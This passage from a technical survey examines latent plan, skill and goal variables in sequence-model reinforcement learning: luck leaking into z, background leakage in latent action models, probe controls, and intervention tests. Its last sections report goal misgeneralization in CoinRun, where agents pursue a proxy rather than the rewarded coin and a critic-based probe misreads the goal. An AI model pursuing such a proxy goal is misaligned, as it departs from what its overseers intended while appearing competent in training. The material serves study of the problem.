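An ordinary KL penalty also limits what z holds, but Yang and colleagues argue that the choice of its weight β is "lose-lose", because the penalty treats information about actions and information about luck alike. If β is too large, z cannot represent different behaviours, and if it is too small, z contains information about luck, which the policy cannot reproduce.

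The chain rule for information makes the trade-off explicit. The information in z about a trajectory is the sum of two parts: $I_{\text{choice}}$, what z adds about each action given the history, and $I_{\text{leak}}$, the sum of the leaks. For a flexible decoder that predicts only actions, and a prior that matches the encoder's average output, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=C-(1-\beta)\,I_{\text{choice}}+\beta\,I_{\text{leak}},$$

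where C is the loss with an empty z. At β = 1 or above, the model gains nothing by recording choices. At β = 0.01, it gains 0.99 for each nat of choice but pays only 0.01 for each nat of luck, so training has little reason to remove luck that has got in.

According to this formula, the best z for any β strictly between 0 and 1 would contain every choice and no luck. The lose-lose argument therefore applies to what networks learn in practice, not to the optimum. In practice, z contains information about luck because actions respond to it. Suppose a walker who slips to the right usually steps left afterwards. The easiest way to make that step predictable from z is to store "steps left at step seven", but this also reveals the slip. A z without luck would have to store how the walker responds to each possible event, which is harder to learn.

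When the decoder predicts rewards and next states as well as actions, the loss becomes $C-(1-\beta)(I_{\text{choice}}+I_{\text{leak}})$. Information about luck then changes the loss exactly as much as the same amount of information about choice, so no value of β can separate them. The return predictor in Kong and colleagues' Latent Plan Transformer creates a similar incentive to encode luck.

Choosing the z with the highest V(z) makes any luck still encoded in z more harmful. If some values of z partly reflect good luck, their predicted returns are too high, and an agent that compares many values is likely to pick one of them.

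### Evidence from the bandit and FrozenLake

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 recorded pulls of the bandit, and it came close to the best possible reward at every setting they tried. A variational model with a KL penalty did about as well when the arms differed greatly, which fits the formula above, but it was sensitive to β when the arms were nearly equal. Imitating only the rewarded pulls gave the same 50/50 choice as conditioning on the reward.

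FrozenLake is a small grid on which the agent moves in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips to one side. For each value of p, the data consisted of 100 trajectories from a trained agent, with a fraction ε of its actions replaced by random ones. The table shows the pattern over five runs.

| Share of random actions (ε) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Decision Transformer, the variational model and dichotomy of control perform similarly |
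| 0.5 | Dichotomy of control does best at every level of slipperiness |
| 0.7 | The other two barely improve on plain imitation, while dichotomy of control still learns a reasonable policy |

The advantage appears where imitation works poorly and the agent has to pick out the better behaviour. On simulated robots with added noise, the variational model and dichotomy of control both generally did better than Decision Transformer. Dichotomy of control helped most clearly on harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid.

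These results measure the agents' rewards, not how much luck remains in z. The comparison with the variational model is also limited, because Yang and colleagues tried only three values of β (0.1, 1 and 10). If their loss is scaled as in the formula, recording choices in z lowers it only when β is 0.1. Testing more values below 1 might have reduced the gap.

### Clusters, separate latents and worst cases

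The ESPER method in *You Can’t Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) still asks for a return, but it sorts trajectories into clusters and labels each trajectory with its cluster's average return instead of its own. An adversarial loss discourages clusters that help a network predict the next state. If the clusters in the bandit are the two arms, every pull of the better arm gets the label 0.9, whether it won or lost, so a request for 0.9 always leads to the better arm.

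Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on tasks including the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random. ESPER's returns matched the requested returns much more closely than those from plain return conditioning. Agents performed worse when the clusters still helped to predict the next state, which is direct evidence that the leak matters.

Yang and colleagues raise three objections to ESPER:

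- It does not account for random rewards. In the bandit, the luck is in the reward, so a penalty on predicting the next state would not stop the clusters from separating wins from losses.
- Clusters with the same average return get the same label. If both doors paid 1, a request for 1 would not say which door to choose, and the policy would mix the two behaviours.
- One of ESPER's theorems fails for policies without memory. Take two successive choices between 0 and 1, and put the sequences 00 and 11 in one cluster and 01 and 10 in the other. The first cluster contains each choice half the time at both steps, so a policy without memory chooses at random twice and produces 01 or 10 half the time.

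The last objection does not apply to a policy that remembers its first choice. Even if the policy has no memory, Yang and colleagues' guarantee holds when rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action, because it concerns the average return, not individual sequences.

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, use two latent variables, one for the policy and one for the world. To act, their system pairs each candidate policy latent with each world latent, predicts the return for each pair, and picks the policy whose worst predicted return is highest. They report better results than earlier methods in simulated driving, where optimism is dangerous because a model conditioned on a high return may predict that the car in front will not brake.

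Planning for the worst case works for choosing between a certain 10 and a rare 100, because their worst outcomes are 10 and 0. It doesn't help in the bandit, where either arm can return nothing. The separation between the policy and world latents also depends on training. Both encoders receive the whole trajectory, and Villaflor and colleagues used a β between 0.0001 and 0.01, so the loss does little to keep luck out of the policy latent. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism. The names "policy" and "world" therefore don't show what each latent holds, and the policy latent needs to be tested for luck like any other.

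Later work also changes the return that the policy receives. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) replaces each trajectory's return with an estimate of the worst return an opponent could force, so that a win against a careless opponent no longer counts as good play. This is useful against an adversary, but it shares the limits of worst-case planning when outcomes depend on chance rather than on an opponent.

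### Background changes in latent actions

In video, much of what changes from one frame to the next has nothing to do with the agent. Researchers have studied this mostly for latent actions, the codes that an encoder infers from two successive frames. In *Learning to Act without Actions*, Schmidt and Jiang (2023) limit how much information the code can hold because they expect the agent's action to be the most compact description of the change, "at least in deterministic environments". On 16 video games, the codes often formed clusters that closely matched the true actions, although training used no action labels.

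Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, work out when this hope is justified, for a model in which everything is linear. The next observation is

$$o'=o+q+\varepsilon,$$

where q is the change caused by the action and ε is every other change. The encoder computes $z=Co+Do'$, and the decoder predicts $\hat o'=Ao+Bz$. Substituting the first equation into the prediction error gives

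$$o'-\hat o'=(I-A-BC-BD)\,o+(I-BD)(q+\varepsilon).$$

If neither kind of change is correlated with the current observation, training can choose A so that the first term vanishes. The remaining loss is the average of $\|(I-BD)(q+\varepsilon)\|^2$. The matrix BD can preserve only as many directions as z has coordinates, so the loss is lowest when BD keeps the directions in which q + ε varies most. This is principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data. The loss does not distinguish the agent's contribution from the rest.

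Suppose z is a single number, the walker's steps change the image with variance 1, and a curtain blowing in the background changes other pixels with variance 4. Training will make z record the curtain's motion, because that leaves an error of 1, whereas recording the steps would leave an error of 4. Adding a second coordinate would let z record the steps too, but it wouldn't remove the curtain's motion from z.

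Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with eight-dimensional actions. When the background changes had half the standard deviation of the agent's changes, z captured the actions first and worked best with eight coordinates. When the background changes had twice the standard deviation, z captured them first, and no size of z excluded them. Independent noise on every pixel did much less harm, because it adds the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change which directions vary most.

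Expert demonstrations make the problem worse. If the decoder can partly predict the action from the current frame, z only has to record the unpredictable part. Suppose the frame predicts 90% of the variance of the walker's steps. The remaining variance is 0.1, so z now records even a curtain with variance 0.25 before it records the rest of the steps. Zhang and colleagues found in simulation that z revealed less about the action when the demonstrator was more deterministic, and they recommend including more varied behaviour in the data.

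### Why the future background gets in

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit background to the linear model. The scene consists of the agent's state and an "exogenous" state, which changes independently of the action. The decoder has to reproduce the next frame, including its background, but it can get information about the next background only through z. An encoder that includes this information in z therefore gets a lower loss.

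They prove that no optimal z is independent of the next background if the background changes vary in every direction of the observation space. This condition reconciles the result with Zhang and colleagues' simulations, where a weak background stayed out of z. A background can stay out of z if it affects only directions that z does not use, but if it affects every direction, whatever z records includes some of it.

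The proof takes any encoder that ignores the next background and replaces it with one that copies as much of the next frame as the decoder can use. The loss falls by at least the variance of the background within the copied directions. Successfully minimizing the loss therefore favors copying the frame.

### The swap test

To check whether a nonlinear model behaves the same way, Lee and colleagues tested LAPA, a latent action model for robot video. They used recordings of a robot arm and copies altered to show a simulated arm of a different design making the same movements. The arm's appearance serves as the exogenous state.

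| Run | Frames the encoder receives | Frame the decoder receives | Correct output if z holds only the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original, then original | Original | Original next frame |
| Altered | Altered, then altered | Altered | Altered next frame |
| Swap | Original, then altered | Original | Original next frame |

In the swap run, the decoder produced a frame resembling the altered one, even though it received only the original arm as input. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy in decibels, where a drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. Compared with the true next frame, the prediction was 7.3 dB worse than in the original run, or roughly five times the error. Compared with the swapped-in frame, it was only 1.9 dB worse than in the altered run, or about one and a half times the error. The altered run was only 1.4 dB worse than the original run, so unfamiliar-looking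 arms do not explain the 7.3 dB drop.

The result shows that z can carry the appearance of the next frame and that the decoder uses it. It does not measure how much appearance z carries in ordinary video, where an arm never changes design between two frames. A model that encodes every change between frames would also encode a change in the arm's design.

In a simulation with the linear model, Lee and colleagues held the state and the action fixed, varied the next background, and measured how much z changed. When the background changed more often, z varied more and a linear probe recovered the action from z less accurately. Information about the background was therefore displacing information about the action.

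### Remedies and their evidence

Earlier systems had already added a few action labels, optical flow (an estimate of how each pixel moves), language descriptions or several camera views. Lee and colleagues explain why such additions help and compare three kinds of remedy:

- *Less sensitive features.* The average size of the background changes is their frequency multiplied by their effect on the observation. A modeller cannot alter the frequency but can choose an image encoder that responds weakly to the background. Lee and colleagues used DINOv2, a pretrained network that often focuses on objects.
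- *Cross-reconstruction.* The encoder receives one version of a movement, and the decoder has to predict another version with a different background. Only what the two versions share is useful, so z tends to keep the movement.
- *Predicting a stable target.* A further loss requires z to predict something that the background barely affects, such as the action or the optical flow.

They tested each remedy by training the same kind of model from scratch on real robot recordings. In the table, a probe error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average movement. The last column gives the swap test's accuracy on the swapped-in frame minus its accuracy on the true one, so a positive number indicates a leak.

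| Training | Error in predicting the arm's movement from z | Swap test (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.419 | +0.69 |
| With action prediction | 0.120 | −3.95 |
| With cross-reconstruction | 0.359 | −3.18 |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.315 | −3.36 |

All three remedies reversed the result of the swap test, and the differences were large compared with the variation across five runs. The low probe error for action prediction is not very surprising, since that model was trained to do much the same thing. The DINOv2 result is more informative because that method used neither action labels nor paired videos. Cross-reconstruction removed most of the leak but lowered the probe error only slightly, so keeping the background out of z is not enough to make z encode the action.

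On a simulated running task with shifting colours and camera angles, the normalised return was 0.05 with the standard model and between 0.15 and 0.18 with the remedies. In a small grid world with random pixels in the bottom row, the standard model's z came to encode the pixels even though its codebook had only five entries. Action labels on 1% of the data prevented this. Zhang and colleagues also found that labelling 1% of the data was enough in their linear simulations. Their proof that labels remove the background assumes that the background and the action affect separate directions of the image, and it shows complete removal only when the label loss has unlimited weight.

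Zhang and colleagues studied another common addition, data augmentation, in which the encoder and decoder receive differently altered versions of the frames. In the linear model, this removes information about the current observation from z, so "no movement" has the same code for every observation. It doesn't separate the action from background changes, because both are changes between the frames.

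The same reasoning applies to trajectory latents, but its strength depends on the decoder. Play-LMP and GROOT-2 predict actions, so encoding a passing pedestrian in z improves their predictions only if the pedestrian affects what the agent does. Co-Reyes and colleagues' state decoder has to predict what happens next in the environment, so encoding any unpredictable change in the states it models improves its predictions.

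### Testing a fitted variable for a leak

The swap test needs paired recordings, which are rarely available. The leak itself can be estimated for any fitted model that comes with recorded actions:

1. Use the trained encoder to infer z for every trajectory, and set some trajectories aside.
2. On the others, train a network to predict the reward and next state from the history, the action and a z taken from a different trajectory.
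3. Train a second network of the same size, but give it the correct z.
4. Compare the average −log p of the two networks on the trajectories set aside, separately for each step. The second network's advantage is an estimate of the leak.
5. As a positive control, attach a known chance event to z, such as the next reward, and check that the advantage appears.

The mismatched z in step 2 gives both networks the same number of inputs. The first network has to use the history well, because any information it misses there will look like a leak when z supplies it. Coarse action records can also make z appear to leak. If the log gives only "turn left" and z also contains the angle of the turn, z improves the prediction of the next position without containing any luck.

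If the policy can act in the environment, a second check compares the return predicted for a value of z with the return the policy achieves when z is set to that value. In the bandit, if z records the reward, setting it to the value for a reward of 1 gives a predicted return of 1 but an average return of 0.5. This check can miss leaked information that doesn't affect the return, such as the movement of a curtain, but it shows whether the leak will mislead a user who sets z.

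A clear improvement in step 4 is evidence against reading z as a goal or a skill, because an agent's goal or skill affects the next state through its actions, which the first network already receives. The improvement is expected if z is a dynamics variable, since such a variable describes how the world responds to actions. To check whether z captures dynamics or luck, one can infer it from one trajectory and use it to predict another in the same environment.

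The earlier example of the icy or dry floor shows the difference. A step slips with probability 0.5 on ice and 0.1 on a dry floor. The table gives the improvement, in nats, in predicting the first step.

| What z records | Same walk | Another walk on the same floor |
|---|---|---|
| Where the walker is heading | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the floor is icy | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Whether the first step slipped | 0.611 | 0.018 |

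Suppose someone walks across the same floor twice and slips the first time. Knowing what the floor is like helps predict both walks equally, but knowing about the slip helps far more with the first. It hardly helps with the second, because a slip is only weak evidence of ice. So if a variable greatly improves predictions of the original trajectory but barely improves predictions of another one, this indicates that it has captured luck.

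A leak of zero doesn't prove that z is a goal, because an empty z also has zero leak, as does a z that records only "turn left at step five". A leak can also be positive because the agent knew something that the recording omits. For example, a driver who has heard a traffic report may plan to avoid the motorway, and a z that records this plan will help to predict the queue that comes into view at the next junction. The queue was not luck from the driver's point of view. But setting z to "avoid the motorway" will not create a queue, so a model that predicts one after such a setting is wrong, because the plan reflected what the driver knew about the queue and did not cause it.

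## Testing what the variable means with probes and interventions

Even if the decoder uses z and z contains no luck, z may not represent what it is named for. In the two-door recordings, it could mean "red door" or "left turn". To find out what z represents, we can probe it by checking which known properties of a trajectory it predicts, or intervene by setting z or the scene by hand and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Probing takes less work and helps narrow down what is worth testing by intervention.

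### Reading z with a probe

Probes, simple predictors like the ones Kang trained on ACT's latent, can check whether z contains a known property. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the labels before looking at z, and include rivals to the favoured reading. For the walks, these could be the door reached, the starting place, the pace and the walker's identity.
2. Use the trained encoder to infer z for every trajectory.
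3. Set aside whole episodes for testing, or all the episodes of some demonstrators.
4. Train the probe on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the episodes set aside.
5. Repeat the last step with the first observation in place of z, with shuffled labels, and with the output of an encoder that has random weights.

The train/test split in step 3 can determine the probe's accuracy. Suppose each of twenty walkers always goes to the same one of two doors, and z records only how a person walks. The probe can learn which gait goes with which door and score close to 100% on other walks by the same people, but it scores about 50% on new walkers. Windows cut from one long recording cause a similar problem, since neighbouring windows may share most of their frames.

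Here are invented results for a probe that predicts the door:

| Probe's input | Labels | Accuracy on new walks |
|---|---|---|
| z | Real | 95% |
| First observation | Real | 80% |
| Output of an untrained encoder | Real | 90% |
| z | Shuffled | 50% |

In this example, people bound for the red door tend to start further left, so starting position alone predicts the door with 80% accuracy. The untrained encoder does well because its input includes the end of the walk, and a random network preserves much of the information in its input. Training adds five percentage points to the untrained encoder's accuracy, which is a much weaker finding than "z predicts the door with 95% accuracy".

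Shuffling labels for a control probe should preserve the structure that a probe could exploit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore moves a whole trajectory's labels to another sequence instead of shuffling them step by step. On one of its tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, and the real probes scored at least 99.97%. A control score well above chance would have suggested a fault in the split.

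*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control for probes of a language model's intermediate states. Early states in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore adds a control that shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 real probes still did better than these controls. For the walks, the equivalent is to shuffle the door labels only among people who started in the same place.

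### What a good score shows

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves all of its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so a high score may reflect the probe more than the representation. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from a language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They define "selectivity" as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

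| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is a tenth of a point better on the real task and far better at memorising. Representations can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

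A control task for trajectories could assign each demonstrator a random door and use it as the label for all of that person's walks. If the probe predicts these labels for new walks by the same people, it can identify individuals, and it may be doing so on the real task too.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks attribute all success on random labels to the probe, even though a representation that clearly encodes word identity makes those labels easy to learn. Its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the representation, which accounts for the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. Control tasks are still common, and the review *Understanding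 AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probes.

With good controls, a high probe score shows that z contains information about the label in a form that is easy to extract. It doesn't show that the decoder uses that information, and it can't distinguish labels that always occur together. In the two-door recordings, a probe for "red door" is also a probe for "left turn", with the same accuracy and selectivity.

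A low score is also ambiguous. If a spiral boundary separates the two doors in z, a linear probe will miss it.

### Plots, traversals and explained variance

Papers often support a claim about what z means with a plot of z coloured by task. Such a plot is a probe without a test set or controls. Tasks that start in different places or involve different speeds would form separate clusters even if z recorded only the starting place or the speed.

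In a traversal, the experimenter changes one coordinate of z in small steps and draws the decoder's output. This is an intervention, but a few hand-picked pictures show only that an effect can occur. Osa and Ikemoto (2019), in *Goal-Conditioned Variational Autoencoder Trajectory Primitives with Continuous and Discrete Latent Codes*, trained a model on 4,000 synthetic variations of four demonstrations, two of grasping a bottle and two of grasping a bag. One of the five continuous coordinates carried significant information. Pictures show it blending one grasp into another, and Osa and Ikemoto conclude that the model learned an interpretable representation. They also report that this coordinate changes the hand's orientation and the shape of the path together, so a user can't bend the path round an obstacle without turning the hand. Drawing scenes and values of z at random, and measuring orientation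 and path separately, would show how often the two change together.

Components can explain most of the variance in a dataset without each having a clear meaning. *Efficient Virtuoso* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes a planner for cars that uses principal component analysis to compress each eight-second path from 160 numbers to 16. The 16 components hold 99.97% of the variance in the training paths (99.7% in another passage). Guillen-Perez describes them as meaningful "modes of motion", based on two pictured paths, one straight and one turning left.

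Variance measures how far the points of a path spread out, which has little to do with why a driver took that path. Suppose the distance that cars cover in eight seconds has a standard deviation of 30 metres, and half the cars also move 3.5 metres into the next lane. The lane change then accounts for 0.3% of the variance in the cars' final positions. A summary could keep 99.6% of that variance and still omit the lane change, which is the only decision the driver made.

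The components probably do preserve such decisions, since at 99.97% they reproduce the paths almost exactly. But this only shows that they are a shorter description of the path. Smooth paths compress well whatever the driver wants, because each position nearly determines the next. The 99.97% figure also describes the 16 components as a group and stays the same if they are rotated among themselves, so it isn't evidence that any single component has a particular meaning.

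The planner receives its goal as a separate input. When that goal was five points on the route the driver took, the best of the planner's 20 attempts was off by 0.25 metres on average, compared with 0.45 metres when the goal was only the end point.

### Disentanglement scores and agreement between runs

A representation is disentangled if each coordinate tracks one factor, such as door or pace. Several scores measure this. The mutual information gap, for example, is the scaled difference between the information that the most informative coordinate and the second most informative one carry about a factor. If one coordinate of z is the door and the other is the pace, the gap for the door is 1. Rotating z by 45 degrees reduces the gap to 0, although a linear probe can still recover the door perfectly from z. The gap also stays the same if the experimenter renames the label from "red door" to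 "left turn".

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* tested such scores on more than 12,000 models of images, trained on seven datasets with six objectives, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and objective and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a model with poor settings but a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

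A practitioner therefore needs a way to recognise the good runs, and the study found none that works without labels. Neither the variational bound nor the reconstruction error reliably identified them. Settings that had scored best with one seed did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials with another seed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was different too. All the disentanglement scores need many true labels or the full generating process, so they can't replace the labels a probe would need. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that the scores sometimes give conflicting results about which representations are disentangled.

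Since the seed matters so much, anyone who names a latent should train the model several times with different seeds and compare the results. For a continuous z, they can fit a linear map from one run's z to another's on half the trajectories and measure R² on the other half. For a discrete z, they can match the labels between runs as well as possible and count agreements. With two equally common values, the best matching gives at least 50% agreement by chance. If one run's z separates the doors and another's separates fast walkers from slow ones, the name "goal" applies at most to the first trained network, not to the method.

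Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run may learn the same wrong meaning for the variable. For example, ten runs trained on the two-door recordings could all learn "left turn".

### Setting z by hand

Three interventions separate most of the readings:

- *Keep z and change the start.* A goal should still lead to the same place, and a skill should still produce the same movements.
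- *Keep the start and change z.* Any difference in behaviour must then come from z or from chance.
- *Carry z from one scene to another.* The experimenter infers z from a recording in the first scene and gives it to the decoder in the second. The test for background changes in robot video worked in a similar way.

It is best to decide how to score an intervention before running it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) counts a change to a model's hidden state as successful only if the intended alternative future follows, the rest of the scene stays as it was, the motion is physically valid, and the effect is specific. For the walks, this could mean that the predicted walk turns to the other door at the same pace without passing through a wall, and that random changes to z of the same size don't have this effect.

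The score should also distinguish the intended change in the output from any other change. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) replaced a language model's hidden state on one problem with its state on another. At one early step, this changed the answer in 91.0% of cases but produced the other problem's answer in only 71.5%. So in about a fifth of cases, the swap disrupted the computation without transferring the content.

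*DexLatentWorld* (2026) reports that latent actions inferred from one hand movement produced a corresponding movement in a different starting scene. The evidence is mostly pictures, and each latent action covers a single transition rather than a whole trajectory.

### Latent goals compared with final states

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) varies z systematically and measures the result. A simulated robot arm pushes blocks on a table. The training labels only compare pairs of images, for instance by marking the one where the blue block is further to the right. From these labels, an encoder learns one coordinate for each property. The agent then trains by choosing values for the blue block's two coordinates as a latent goal z, and its reward increases as the encoded state gets closer to z.

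After training, the experimenters stepped through a grid of values of z, ran the policy with each one, and correlated each coordinate of z with the block's final position. They compared the method with SkewFit, which learns its latent goals without labels, using the SkewFit coordinates that best matched the block's position.

| Blocks on the table | Direction | SkewFit | With comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
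| 1 | x | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 | y | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 2 | x | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 2 | y | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 3 | x | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 3 | y | 0.38 | 0.89 |

With labels, z still controlled the block's position when there were other blocks on the table. The comparison with SkewFit is less certain, because over five seeds its 95% intervals for three blocks were wider than the range from −1 to 1. About 1,024 labelled comparisons were generally enough, although the encoder's coordinates became noticeably less accurate when one label in ten was wrong.

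In this system, z is a goal by design, because the policy is rewarded for reaching it. The correlations confirm that the policy learned to reach it under ordinary conditions. A further test would be to place an obstacle in the block's usual path and check whether the block still ends up in the same place when z is the same.

### Plans and skills in 2026

In *Reasoning as a Distribution*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) add a plan variable, z, to a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. z represents a decision, such as which of two cubes to pick up. The policy draws z from a learned distribution, and a small classifier can push the draw towards a requested decision. As they increased the push, the share of runs that followed the request rose from 0.48 to 0.94, with 96 runs at each strength. Pushing the policy's actions directly, with no plan, gave no reliable gain.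 When they applied opposing signals at the same time in another test, the plan determined which cube the arm went for in all 240 runs.

Cercola and colleagues also tested when a plan matters. If the scene already reveals the decision, the policy can ignore z, just as a decoder can when it receives the final state. When they changed only the demonstrations, so that the scene revealed less, the difference in behaviour between opposite requests rose from 0.19 to 0.65. If changing z has no effect, one should therefore check that the scene left the choice open before concluding that z is meaningless.

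These tests show that z selects a cube, but not whether z represents the cube itself or its position on the table. Swapping the cubes' positions while keeping z fixed would distinguish these possibilities.

*Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses "skill" in the everyday sense of a person's lasting ability. Its main data are 1,545 laps by 95 people in a driving simulator. Each driver has one z, shared by all their laps and divided into six parts for subskills such as vehicle handling and gaze control. The model predicts a lap by blending typical novice laps with an expert's. Separate drills and tests measure each subskill.

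During training, they sometimes replace one part of a driver's z with the same part of another driver's. The predicted lap must then yield the other driver's measurement for that subskill. They compared the full method with a version trained without these swaps, using three scores (standard errors in brackets):

| Score | With swaps | Without swaps |
|---|---|---|
| How well each part predicts its own measurements rather than others | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.24 (0.08) |
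| How far a swap changes only the intended features of the lap | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| How strongly each part affects its own feature, relative to other parts | 2.11 (0.46) | 1.76 (0.19) |

Schrum and colleagues conclude that the swaps are the main source of the separation between subskills. The first score supports this, but the differences in the other two are small compared with their standard errors. The swaps didn't improve predictions of the laps, where the error was 2.75 with and without them. The second and third scores also measure changes in the model's predicted laps, not in real driving. Training with swaps rewards much the same properties that the scores measure.

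The best independent evidence comes from a professional coach, who rated the overall skill of 22 drivers who were not in the training data. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the model's estimates (95% interval 0.56 to 0.94). Because the coach rated only overall skill, this supports a single scale from novice to expert but not the six named parts of z. The similarity of 0.995 between a driver's z on repeated trials is weaker evidence than it seems, because a z that was the same for every driver would score 1. A direct test of the parts would be to coach drivers in gaze control alone and check whether only that part of z changes.

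### The colour swap

To try the colour swap on a trained model, we take one value, $z_1$, from a recorded walk that turned left to the red door, and another, $z_2$, from a walk that turned right to the blue door. We first run the model with each value in the recorded room to confirm that each still leads to the expected door. Then we put red on the right and blue on the left, and run the model 50 times with each value. The table shows five invented results. Each cell gives the number of right turns to red, left turns to blue, and runs that reach neither door.

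| Runs with $z_1$ | Runs with $z_2$ | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| 46 / 2 / 2 | 3 / 45 / 2 | "Red door" |
| 3 / 45 / 2 | 46 / 2 / 2 | "Left turn" |
| 25 / 23 / 2 | 24 / 24 / 2 | Neither: z has no visible effect in this room |
| 46 / 2 / 2 | 45 / 3 / 2 | Neither: the model goes right to red whatever z is |
| 5 / 6 / 39 | 6 / 5 / 39 | Neither: the model can't cope with the room |

Without the $z_2$ runs, the result in the fourth row would look like strong support for "red door". Those runs show that changing z made no difference.

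If z had no effect and both turns were equally likely, 50 runs would produce 25 right turns on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A count of 30 would be unremarkable, but 46 is about six standard deviations above the mean. These runs all use one trained network, and more of them wouldn't show what a network trained from a different seed would learn. The experiment therefore needs several networks as well as many runs.

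Even the first result doesn't prove that z is a goal, because a model that steers towards anything red would produce it too. One can test for this by putting a barrier across the direct path to the red door. The trajectory should go round the barrier if the model has a goal, and run into it if the model only steers towards red.

The result is also evidence about the model, not the demonstrators. No recording shows red on the right, so the training data don't determine what the model does there. Its behavior depends on which features the network learns more easily. Finding out what the demonstrators wanted requires observing them in the swapped room.

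### Separating a goal from its usual companions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of test on agents trained by reward. These agents have no explicit z, but the question is still whether they learned to pursue what earned the reward or something that always came with it.

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened consistently across training seeds, so agreement between runs is not enough to confirm the intended meaning.

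An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the test needs a base rate. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than any pursuit of the coin. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin.

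Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that inferred both candidate rewards from unlabelled test levels and learned which one was right from a single human choice. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels and turned back for coins it had passed. After passing a coin, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. Turning back is better evidence of a goal than the success rate, because an agent that only runs to the right can still reach some coins but would never turn back for one.

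The goals "go right" and "go to the end wall" also lead to the same behavior in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues distinguished them with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases, the agent went through the wall and kept going right. Yet its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest value just before the wall, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would stop there. Any probe, including one on a sequence model's activations, can similarly suggest a goal that doesn't match the agent's behavior.

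In a maze experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the reward can't explain the preference for colour.

More varied training reduces the ambiguity. When 2% of CoinRun's training levels placed the coin randomly, the agents pursued it much more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze with cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept relying on the location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. For the two-door model, adding some recordings from swapped rooms to the training data would be better than discovering the wrong reading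 afterwards, but nobody can say in advance how many it would take.

### Scenes that the model can handle

The two interpretations must predict different behavior in a test scene. The model must also be able to act sensibly there, because otherwise its behavior is not evidence for either interpretation. CoinRun meets both conditions. The agents had trained on many generated levels, so new layouts were routine, and only the coin's position was unusual.

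A separate test of competence can use a scene that is just as unfamiliar but in which the readings don't conflict. In the two-door room, one could give both doors new colours or repaint the walls. If the model still reaches a door nearly every time, novelty alone is unlikely to explain its failures in the swapped room.

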